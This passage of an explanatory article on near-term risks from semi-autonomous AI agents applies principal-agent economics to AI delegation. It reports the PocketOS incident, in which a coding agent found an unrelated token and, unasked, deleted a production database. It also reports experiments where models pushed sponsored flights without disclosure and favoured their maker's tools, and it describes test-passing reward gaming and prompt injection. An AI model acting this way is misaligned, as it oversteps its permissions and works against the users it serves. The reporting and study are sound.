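# Near-term risks from semi-autonomous AI agents acting for people

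## What is a semi-autonomous AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An agent is semi-autonomous when a person sets its task and can in principle approve, stop or correct its actions, but it takes several steps without human direction. Companies sell such agents for writing software, filling in web forms, making bookings and updating business records. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from the economic theory of delegation.

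The model inside an agent is often a general-purpose one that also serves as a chat assistant. A chat assistant answers a person, who then decides whether to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

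Simple agents that play board games have existed for decades. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) dates the present wave to 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped software around a language model so that a user could give it a goal instead of a question. Those early agents usually got stuck. At a workshop in May 2024, the organisers asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents fail partly because the chance of an error grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from an error, completes a twenty-step task only 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Reliability has since improved considerably. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that the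 model Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, a figure cited in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Researchers still have no standard definition of an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that even the leading developers differ in emphasis, with OpenAI stressing that an agent finishes tasks independently for its user and Anthropic stressing that the model directs its own process and tool use.

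### The agent loop

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find a train from York to London on Friday morning and buy the cheapest ticket, for no more than £60. A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot open a web page or pay for anything. The software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an agent that buys train tickets would follow the same cycle.

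The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools (here a web browser), a description of what the agent may do and when it must ask, some facts about the computer it runs on, and finally the traveller's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. Here the model produces a tool call to open a timetable page. The harness opens the page, adds its contents to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model uses Friday's train times to choose the next action, perhaps a search for fares. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, such as a note that the ticket is in the traveller's inbox, and control returns to the traveller.

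In this design the model retains nothing between calls. Its memory of the task is the record that the harness resends with each call, and this record keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. When the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. The model can then take the £60 limit into account only if the shorter record preserves it.

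Permissions are the accounts, files, commands and money that an agent can technically use, whether or not its task needs them. If the traveller's browser holds a saved bank card, the agent can spend whatever the card allows, because the £60 limit is only a sentence in the prompt. A harness can enforce limits in software. For example, Codex runs its built-in command-line tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted access to files and the network. Bolin explains that the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere, which must enforce their own limits.

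Some products require the user's approval after the model chooses an action and before the harness executes it. When the model requests the purchase, the harness holds the request until the traveller approves it on screen. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites, requires approval at checkout, whereas Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, runs on its own once the user has started it.

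Others besides the principal have a stake in the purchase. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a travel agency that offers the ticket agent to its customers. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as the railway company or a passenger whose booking the agent cancels by mistake.

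### Degrees of agency

No sharp line separates agents from other software, so researchers tend to grade systems instead. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics and count a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it.
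- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its design or training aimed at a particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

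A search engine has little agency and leaves every action to the user. In Chan and colleagues' example of a literature review, the user has to type the queries, open the results, read the papers and write the text. The engine does rank pages by an objective, their relevance, but it answers queries largely one at a time.

A chat assistant scores higher on underspecification, since a student can ask it for a review of research on sleep and memory without explaining how to write one. It can also make a plan. Its goal-directedness is harder to rate because "give a helpful answer" is a vague objective. Its directness of impact is still low because the answer has no effect until somebody uses it.

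A coding agent scores high on all four. When its user reports that a program fails an automated test, the agent looks for the cause, edits files, reruns the test and revises its edits based on the result. Passing the test is a measurable objective, each edit depends on what the last one did, and the files change whether or not a person has read the edits. The coding agent and the chat assistant may run on the same model, in which case the difference is in the harness.

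Toner and colleagues use a similar list but also grade the setting a system works in. The ticket agent would count as less agentic if it could reach only a railway's booking service, and more agentic if it could freely use the open internet.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that using it does not shift responsibility from people to machines. They also distinguish agency from autonomy, which engineers use to mean running for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots, for example, are highly autonomous but affect only the product in front of them.

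### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the role that the design leaves to the user. Scales of this sort have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces their ancestry to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and to the levels of driving automation. Applied to the train ticket, the levels look like this:

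| Level | User's role | How the agent helps to buy the ticket | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests searches or summarises fares when the traveller asks | Makes the plan and starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | It compares fares while the traveller checks connections | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | It does most of the work and asks about preferences, such as a direct train | Gives feedback and requests changes |
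| 4 | Approver | It picks the train and asks only for a password or for consent to pay | Approves or refuses consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | It buys the ticket, working around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

Levels 2 to 4 are semi-autonomous. At level 1, a person still directs the work. Level 5 is a borderline case because the user can stop the agent but cannot approve or correct anything, and some researchers argue that nobody should build such agents. Other writers define the term more narrowly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls systems "semi-autonomous" if they cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. An agent that pays for the ticket without being asked would not meet that definition.

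Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Users also help decide how much autonomy an agent has. In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for approval of every action, but users could turn the requests off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 per cent by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping), against 5 per cent for beginners. They had moved from checking each step to watching and intervening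 when needed, so the same product ran with more autonomy for them than for newcomers.

### Agents in use

The 2025 AI Agent Index describes 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues selected them from 95 candidates using three sets of criteria. To meet the agency criteria, a product had to reach at least level 2, pursue a high-level goal by making three or more tool calls on its own, change things in its environment, and handle loosely worded instructions across different tasks. It also had to be significant, and a developer worth a billion dollars or at least 10,000 web searches was enough to show this. Finally, it had to be a public, general-purpose product that people can use without engineering skills. The criteria exclude agents that companies use only internally and tools that only write code. Claude Code qualified because it can perform general tasks through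 code.

The researchers sorted the agents by how people use them:

- Twelve are chat applications with tools, among them Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. The chat-first assistants in this group mostly work at levels 1 to 3, carrying out a set of actions and then waiting for the next message.
- Five are browser agents such as Comet, which operate web pages, or in some cases a whole phone or computer. They work at levels 4 and 5 and offer little chance to intervene midway.
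- Thirteen are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own processes. An employee designs the agent at level 1 or 2. Once deployed it often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an event such as a new email can set it off with nobody involved.

A single product can span several levels. ChatGPT answers ordinary questions at level 1 and can carry out actions on the web at level 4, all in the same window. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously have none.

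Developers publish little about safety. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, 240 entries in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. For 25 agents the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a published safety report that covers the agent and not just the model inside it. By contrast, nine agents had published capability test scores. The AI Agent Index website reports that developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour for four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

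These figures measure disclosure. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, ran no tests of their own and received substantive comments from only four developers, so some companies may have tested more than they published. The figures also don't show a trend between editions. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, found a public safety policy for 13 of 67 systems, about 19 per cent, while half of the agents in the second edition are covered by a safety or trust framework. But the first edition included 18 academic projects, and the second covered only the most prominent products.

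Agents seem less autonomous in recorded use than in the product descriptions. Anthropic studied a sample of nearly a million tool calls by business customers and other outside developers from late 2025 and early 2026, and found that almost half were for software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the threshold for the longest 0.1 per cent rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures all come from one company, which used its own model to classify the tool calls and could not see what its customers' wider systems did with them.

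Later in 2026, step-by-step approval was becoming less popular. In August, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed Claude Code's "auto mode" on his weblog. The mode blocks some actions automatically, which he considered better than constant requests for consent that tired users click through. Rules have developed more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also from August, describes governance for agents as only just emerging. It lists ten principles, including interruptibility, human oversight and least privilege, which means giving an agent no more permissions than its task needs. Workable tools already exist for some of these principles, but methods for groups of interacting agents remain a research problem.

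### Near-term risks

Near-term risks are harms possible with agents in use now or expected within a few years, typically scams and leaks of private data. Feng and colleagues contrast these immediate harms with gradual ones, such as the loss of human skills or of society's control over its own affairs, which build up over many uses and are harder to trace to any one action.

Buying the train ticket can go wrong in four ways. An accident is harm that neither the principal nor an attacker intended, as when the agent misreads the date and buys a non-refundable ticket. Overreach means going beyond the task or breaking a stated limit to finish it, as when the agent finds no fare under the £60 limit and pays £85. An attack is an outsider's attempt to turn the agent against its principal. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker places text where the agent will read it, perhaps on a fake ticket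 site, so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. Misuse is harm that the principal intends, as when someone has the agent buy hundreds of tickets with stolen card numbers.

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage such as deleting the wrong files. The distinction also affects which remedies work. A bank-enforced spending cap on the traveller's card would limit the loss from an accident, overreach or an attack. It would do little about misuse, because a principal who means harm can choose which cards the agent uses.

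## What does the principal-agent model explain about AI agents?

The principal-agent model is the standard economic account of delegation. A principal hands a job to an agent, the two want different things, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. Economists built the model to study people, such as shareholders and the managers who run their companies. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI. Kolt finds the theory useful for identifying problems but doubts its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement. These may fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act faster than people can follow.

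### Agency cost

Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the idea of agency cost in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They consider a manager who owns all of her company. If she spends $1,000 of its money on a nicer office, she bears the whole $1,000. Once she has sold 60 per cent of the shares, the same office costs her only $400, so she will buy things she would have refused before. The new shareholders can pay auditors to watch her (monitoring), and she can reassure them at her own expense, for example by accepting limits on her powers (bonding). Some waste will remain (the residual loss). Agency cost is the sum of all three.

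A business that uses a coding agent has the same kinds of costs. It pays engineers to review the agent's work, the agent's developer may pay for outside testing to win customers' trust, and some bugs still remain. A business that counts only the bugs will underestimate the cost of delegation.

Agency costs arise because the principal lacks information. Hidden action means the principal cannot see what the agent did. The traveller who asked for a cheap train ticket sees the ticket but not the fares the agent skipped. Hidden information means the agent's side knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as how often the agent fails. Customers have little of this information because most developers in the AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results.

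AI agents differ from human workers in that a harness can record every tool call, so their actions need not be hidden. But somebody still has to read the record, and it does not show why the model chose those actions.

### The linear contract

When a principal cannot see effort, it can pay for results instead. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such contracts in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987). In the textbook version, a firm pays a salesperson a fixed amount plus a share of output, and output equals effort plus noise. The symbols are:

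- e is the salesperson's effort, which the firm cannot observe.
- σ² is the variance of the noise, meaning how much luck affects output. The noise averages zero.
- c sets how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. Effort e costs the salesperson c·e²/2.
- r is the salesperson's aversion to risk.
- b is the share of output that the salesperson receives.

One more unit of effort earns the salesperson b and costs c·e, so the salesperson stops at e = b/c. A larger share therefore produces more effort. It also makes pay depend more on luck, and this risk costs the salesperson r·b²·σ²/2. The firm has to make up for both the effort and the risk through the fixed payment, or the salesperson will work elsewhere. The best share is the one that maximises their combined gain, which is b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

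b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

The share falls when luck matters more, when the salesperson dislikes risk more or when effort is more costly. If c = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the best share is one half and the salesperson puts in effort of 0.5. If the firm could observe effort and pay for it directly, effort would be 1 and the combined gain would be 0.5. Under the contract, the gain is 0.25. Half of the shortfall comes from the missing effort and half from the risk the salesperson carries.

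### Rewarding what is measured

Most jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom showed that a reward for the measurable part can draw effort away from the rest. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

In a simplified version of the argument, a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends ten hours a week on preparation, split equally between test practice and teaching pupils to reason. Suppose both parts are essential, so that the value of her work is the product of the hours spent on each, 5 × 5 = 25. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. She now works twelve hours, but any hour spent on reasoning reduces her bonus, so she puts all twelve into test practice. The value of her work falls to 12 × 0 = 0, so the school would have done better to pay no bonus. Holmström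 and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or none, can be best when an important part of a job is hard to measure.

The same problem can arise when a developer trains a coding agent. The developer gives the model programming tasks, runs automated tests on its code and adjusts the model to make passing code more likely. The tests check whether the program gives the right answers for certain inputs, but usually not whether the code is secure or whether another programmer could maintain it. If the score consists only of passed tests, training favours any code that passes, including code that fits the test cases and fails on all other inputs.

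The test score here corresponds to the teacher's bonus, but the analogy with pay is loose. A model is not obviously averse to risk, and with r = 0 the linear formula gives b = 1, the strongest possible incentive. The multi-task result does not depend on r. It arises whenever the measured and unmeasured parts of a job compete and the principal rewards only the measured part. A developer can respond by measuring more, for instance by having reviewers grade the code for security, or by giving the test score less weight.

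### When delegation pays

A principal can also ask whether to delegate at all. Suppose an agent saves a business $50 each time it does a task, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a mistake that costs $100,000. The expected loss from mistakes is $100,000 ÷ 1,000 = $100 per task, so delegation loses the business $50 per task on average, even though it goes well 999 times in 1,000.

Suppose that a $5 review catches a share q of these mistakes before they do harm. The average result is 50 − 5 − 100 × (1 − q) dollars, which is zero when q = 0.55. Delegation with review therefore avoids an average loss only if the reviewer catches at least 55 per cent of the mistakes.

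| Arrangement | Saving | Cost of review | Expected loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $50 | $0 | $100 | −$50 |
| Review that catches 20% | $50 | $5 | $80 | −$35 |
| Review that catches 55% | $50 | $5 | $45 | $0 |
| Review that catches 90% | $50 | $5 | $10 | +$35 |
| Agent alone, loss capped at $20,000 | $50 | $0 | $20 | +$30 |

In the second row, the review is worth its price because it improves the result by $15, but the business would still do better to keep the task in-house. The last row shows that tighter permissions can achieve as much as a good reviewer if they actually limit the damage.

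Experience is a poor guide to risks of this size. A business that delegates the task 1,000 times has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no serious mistake (0.999 to the power of 1,000). It would then have saved $50,000 and have no sign that the arrangement loses money on average. The business also has more reason to delegate if somebody else bears part of the loss. If $60,000 of the $100,000 falls on customers who receive no compensation, the business's own expected loss is $40 per task. It will delegate because it gains $10 per task on average, although the business and its customers together still lose $50.

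### Incomplete instructions

In practice, instructions leave open much of what counts as a mistake, although this section has so far assumed that the principal knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), compare this to the problem of incomplete contracts in economics. No contract covers every situation, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward a developer uses to train an AI system is incomplete for similar reasons.

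Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. Somebody later puts a vase in its path. A human mover would walk around the vase even though the employment contract doesn't mention vases, because movers know that employers and courts expect them to avoid careless damage. The robot has only its reward to guide it, and that reward gives the vase no value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms of the community around them.

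Language models learn a good deal about such norms from text, so an agent today would probably do better than the robot. Judging particular cases is still difficult. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. "Buy at the best price" is normally a sensible reading of a grocery list, but in a shortage the agent has to weigh a very high price against going without a staple food. In Kolt's broader example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without specifying which methods are acceptable or when the agent should report back.

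More detailed instructions help, but writing them takes time. If an employee's time costs $50 an hour, an hour spent writing instructions cancels the whole saving on the task above. The alternative is to decide in advance whether the agent will pause for its principal's approval in cases the instructions don't cover, or run unattended and leave those decisions to the model.

### Divided loyalty

The basic economic model has one principal and one agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out that several parties shape an AI agent's behaviour. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third may write the harness, and the user supplies the request. Each company can build in preferences that conflict with the user's, most of which the user can't see. Under the law of agency, by contrast, a human agent is supposed to be loyal to the principal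 alone.

Riedl and Desai illustrate the conflict with a purchase. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns of the cheaper offer.

The harness can bias an agent's choices without anyone instructing it. *The Quiet Bundling*, a blog report, describes an experiment in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each had to add an AI feature to a program and choose which company's software kit to use. Left to choose freely, Claude Code picked Anthropic's kit more than 80 per cent of the time and Codex picked OpenAI's almost always. The researchers then told each agent, with invented figures, that the rival's kit was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code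 still chose Anthropic's kit in 88 per cent of runs. The same model without the Claude Code harness chose it in 16 per cent.

The researchers attribute the difference to a note in the harness about when to use Anthropic's tools. The note was not an instruction to prefer them, though the model's written reasoning in one run treated it as one. A customer might be happy with tools from a single supplier. The agents also did not favour their own company in every task, since neither gave noticeably better marks to code that carried its own maker's name.

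### Agents that sell

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the deployer has a financial interest in the user's choice. Twenty-three models played a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see, suggested favouring airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

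The researchers varied the commission and the user's wealth to estimate how much each party's interests affected the recommendation. Most models started from a high rate of sponsored recommendations, and the user's interests changed that rate more consistently than the size of the commission did. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one about 21 per cent of the time on average.

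In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, so a user could check every fact in the reply and still not learn why the model had brought up the sponsored airline.

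*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were simply following instructions, which is normally what people want from them, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best one for the traveller. Both points limit what the experiment can show, and it does not measure how often companies give such instructions. But the prompt only suggested favouring the sponsors, and the models responded to it very differently from one another, so the instruction alone does not explain the results. The experiment does show that a deployer can turn many models against a user's financial interest with a few sentences.

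Published advertising policies describe something milder, in which ads do not change the assistant's answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI was testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for users of its Free and Go plans, while Anthropic stated that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses.

Evidence from human buyers is less clear about harm. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers each chose an e-book to keep. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, while others talked to a chat assistant instructed to persuade them to pick sponsored titles. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), persuasion substantially increased how often readers chose sponsored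 books, which the experimenters had selected at random. Readers could then swap their book for a dollar. There was no significant drop in how many kept it, so this measure did not show that persuasion made readers value their choice less.

Users may be able to protect themselves with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of Wu and colleagues' study with twelve models. Adding a short request for a table to the user's message cut sponsored recommendations about 47-fold in ten open models and to zero in two older OpenAI models. The repeat also found a lower starting rate for GPT-4o, 45 per cent against roughly 71 per cent in the original, so the exact percentages in this research are uncertain. The request also helps only users who suspect they need it. Wu and colleagues found that even a system prompt telling the model to consider only the customer's interest did not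 work for some models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Agents that bargain

An agent can also serve its user badly because the other party has a better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. No human intervened once trading began. The employees honoured the deals from one version of the market, in which agents agreed 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

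In other versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

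The employees didn't notice which model had served them worse. They gave deals by Opus an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Economists call this hidden information, because the users could not judge the quality of their agents. Customers who cannot tell a good agent from a poor one have little reason to pay for the good one. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and the sums were small. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) came to a similar conclusion from simulated consumer negotiations, in which users with less capable agents lost significant money to stronger agents.

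### Failures without a conflict of interest

The weaker agents in *Project Deal* were worse at bargaining, not disloyal, and much of the evidence on shopping agents also shows poor performance rather than disloyalty. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether an agent chose it, when everything else was equal. The preferred position differed between models, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved it from the bottom row to the top. Sellers can exploit such weaknesses. When the researchers had an AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents, the products' market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average.

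*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when search worked perfectly. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. No party had asked the agents to do this, and rewarding them for loyalty to the customer would not have fixed it.

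The human model also assumes that agents respond to rewards and penalties. An AI agent receives no wage and does not fear dismissal. As Cheong and colleagues note, it has no assets or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Training shapes its behaviour, so a developer in a sense sets its incentives in advance, but a principal who uses the finished product cannot offer it a reward for good work.

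The companies behind an agent fit the theory much better. They earn money from it, know more about it than their customers and can lose business when it performs badly. The economic analysis of conflicts of interest applies almost unchanged when the problem is a commission or a preference for in-house products. Faults such as misreading a date or habitually taking the first offer have to be fixed through engineering, though the theory still helps to estimate the time and money needed to check for them.

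### What the economic literature can and cannot settle

The economist Robin Hanson uses agency theory to question forecasts that delegation to AI will leave people much worse off. Economists have studied agency problems for decades, and their models typically find modest losses, so he thinks those who consider AI radically different need to argue for that view.

Part of this debate concerns agency rent, which is what an agent earns above the minimum it would accept. Rent differs from agency cost. In the linear contract, the firm can set the fixed payment so that the salesperson receives exactly that minimum, which makes the rent zero even though hidden effort and risk have halved the combined gain. Rents appear when agents have private information or when the principal cannot fine them for failure, and competition between agents reduces them. The theory therefore suggests that complex tasks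 tend to raise rents from AI, while cheap copies of the same software should lower them.

There are several reasons why existing models reveal little about accidents with AI:

- Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An accident often involves an action that nobody thought of.
- Few have an agent that is more capable than its principal.
- Their results depend heavily on details, so findings about one kind of job may not carry over to another.
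- They usually assume that courts will enforce the contract.
- Rent measures what the agent gains from the job. Harm to outsiders, or harm done later with the proceeds, does not appear in it.

Hanson replies that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. If this ruined the standard models, he argues, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. A few have written models with unaware principals, but other economists consider these uninformative because the harm follows almost directly from the assumption that the principal has overlooked a possible action. Hanson answers that simple models such as supply and demand are useful too. Commentators also disagree about enforcement. Developers direct an AI system mainly through training and code, so some commentators think courts matter less than they do for human contracts.

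The gap between theory and practice seems narrower for the agents now on sale than for the far more capable systems in these forecasts. A principal can at least list the accounts and files an agent can reach, though it is harder to foresee what the agent will do with them. A model can include the harm from a mistake that its author has thought of, but the 1-in-1,000 figure in the delegation calculation has to come from observation.

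### Attitudes to risk

Even with reliable figures, two principals may reasonably make different decisions. Suppose better software cuts the chance of the $100,000 mistake to 1 in 4,000. The expected loss falls to $25 per task, and delegating saves $25 per task on average. A large company that runs the task thousands of times would accept those odds. A freelancer with $100,000 in savings might refuse, because a single mistake would use up all of that money.

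Designers disagree about whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. On one view, the agent represents the user, so it should take the risks the user would take. Someone who asks a cautious friend to invest their money could fairly complain if the friend gambled with it, even if the gamble paid off. On the other view, an agent is a tool, and its makers should set its attitude to risk or keep it within limits, as they do with other products that can hurt people. A reckless user's agent may endanger third parties who never agreed to the risk.

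Copying users' attitudes to risk is also difficult in practice. People's past decisions and their own general descriptions of how cautious they are predict their behaviour better than their choices in hypothetical lotteries do. These self-descriptions are coarse, so sorting users into a few broad classes, as financial advisers do, may work better than building an elaborate model of each user.

Fulay (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, studied a parallel question in politics by having language models predict how people would vote on policies. Some models imitated the person, and others gave weight to the person's long-term interests. The second approach agreed more closely with experts on well-understood issues, but leaned further towards the model's own default opinions on issues without clear agreement. Voting is not the same as risking money, but an agent that overrides its user's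 appetite for risk would face a similar difficulty. It might prevent an obvious blunder, but where sensible people disagree, it would replace the user's preference with its developer's.

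## How do agents cause harm when nobody attacks them?

An agent can cause serious harm while doing an ordinary job for someone with good intentions. In the best-known cases, a coding agent deleted valuable data because it had access to the data and acted without accounting for the consequences. Most of the evidence comes from the people affected and the companies whose products failed, and their accounts often conflict. In 2026, researchers began to recreate such incidents as experiments, which can test the alleged causes.

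### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data on which those firms relied. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The sequence of events comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that he published on the social network X the next day:

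1. Cursor was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
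4. The token turned out to work for every other operation too. Cursor sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's system obeyed without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, which disappeared within nine seconds.
6. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared as well. The newest copy that Crane could find was three months old.

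The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway restored the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then, PocketOS had been without three months of its records for well over a day. The permanent loss was much smaller than Crane's post suggested, but the deletion had already disrupted his customers.

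### The founder's account and the provider's

A few days later, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the main facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, nobody had told it to delete a database, and Railway's system treated the command like any other authorised request. The two sides differ on most other points.

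| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Nothing warned him that it could delete data, and Railway offered no narrower kind | It had the broadest of several levels of access. Narrower ones existed, but the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | The system had no safeguard of any kind | The agent used an older route that deleted data at once. On Railway's website, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion |
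| The backups | They were on the same volume and went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site |
| The main fault | Railway's design, and Cursor's failure to follow its own safety rules | An agent that misjudged its task, using a token with far more access than the work required |

Crane wrote before the recovery, so he based his claim about the backups on what he could see at the time. He also quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane and Railway both had a stake in the outcome, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its safety features. But within days Railway changed its system so that a deletion made through any route can be undone for 48 hours, which supports Crane's complaint that the old design was dangerous.

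Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied that he had not given it access and that the agent had found it, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The risk is equally large either way, because a token in a file that the agent can read is one of its permissions. But the difference matters for prevention, because a principal cannot remove a token without knowing that it is there and what it can do. The agent also overreached, because its task did not call for searching for the token.

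### Replit, Kiro and OpenClaw

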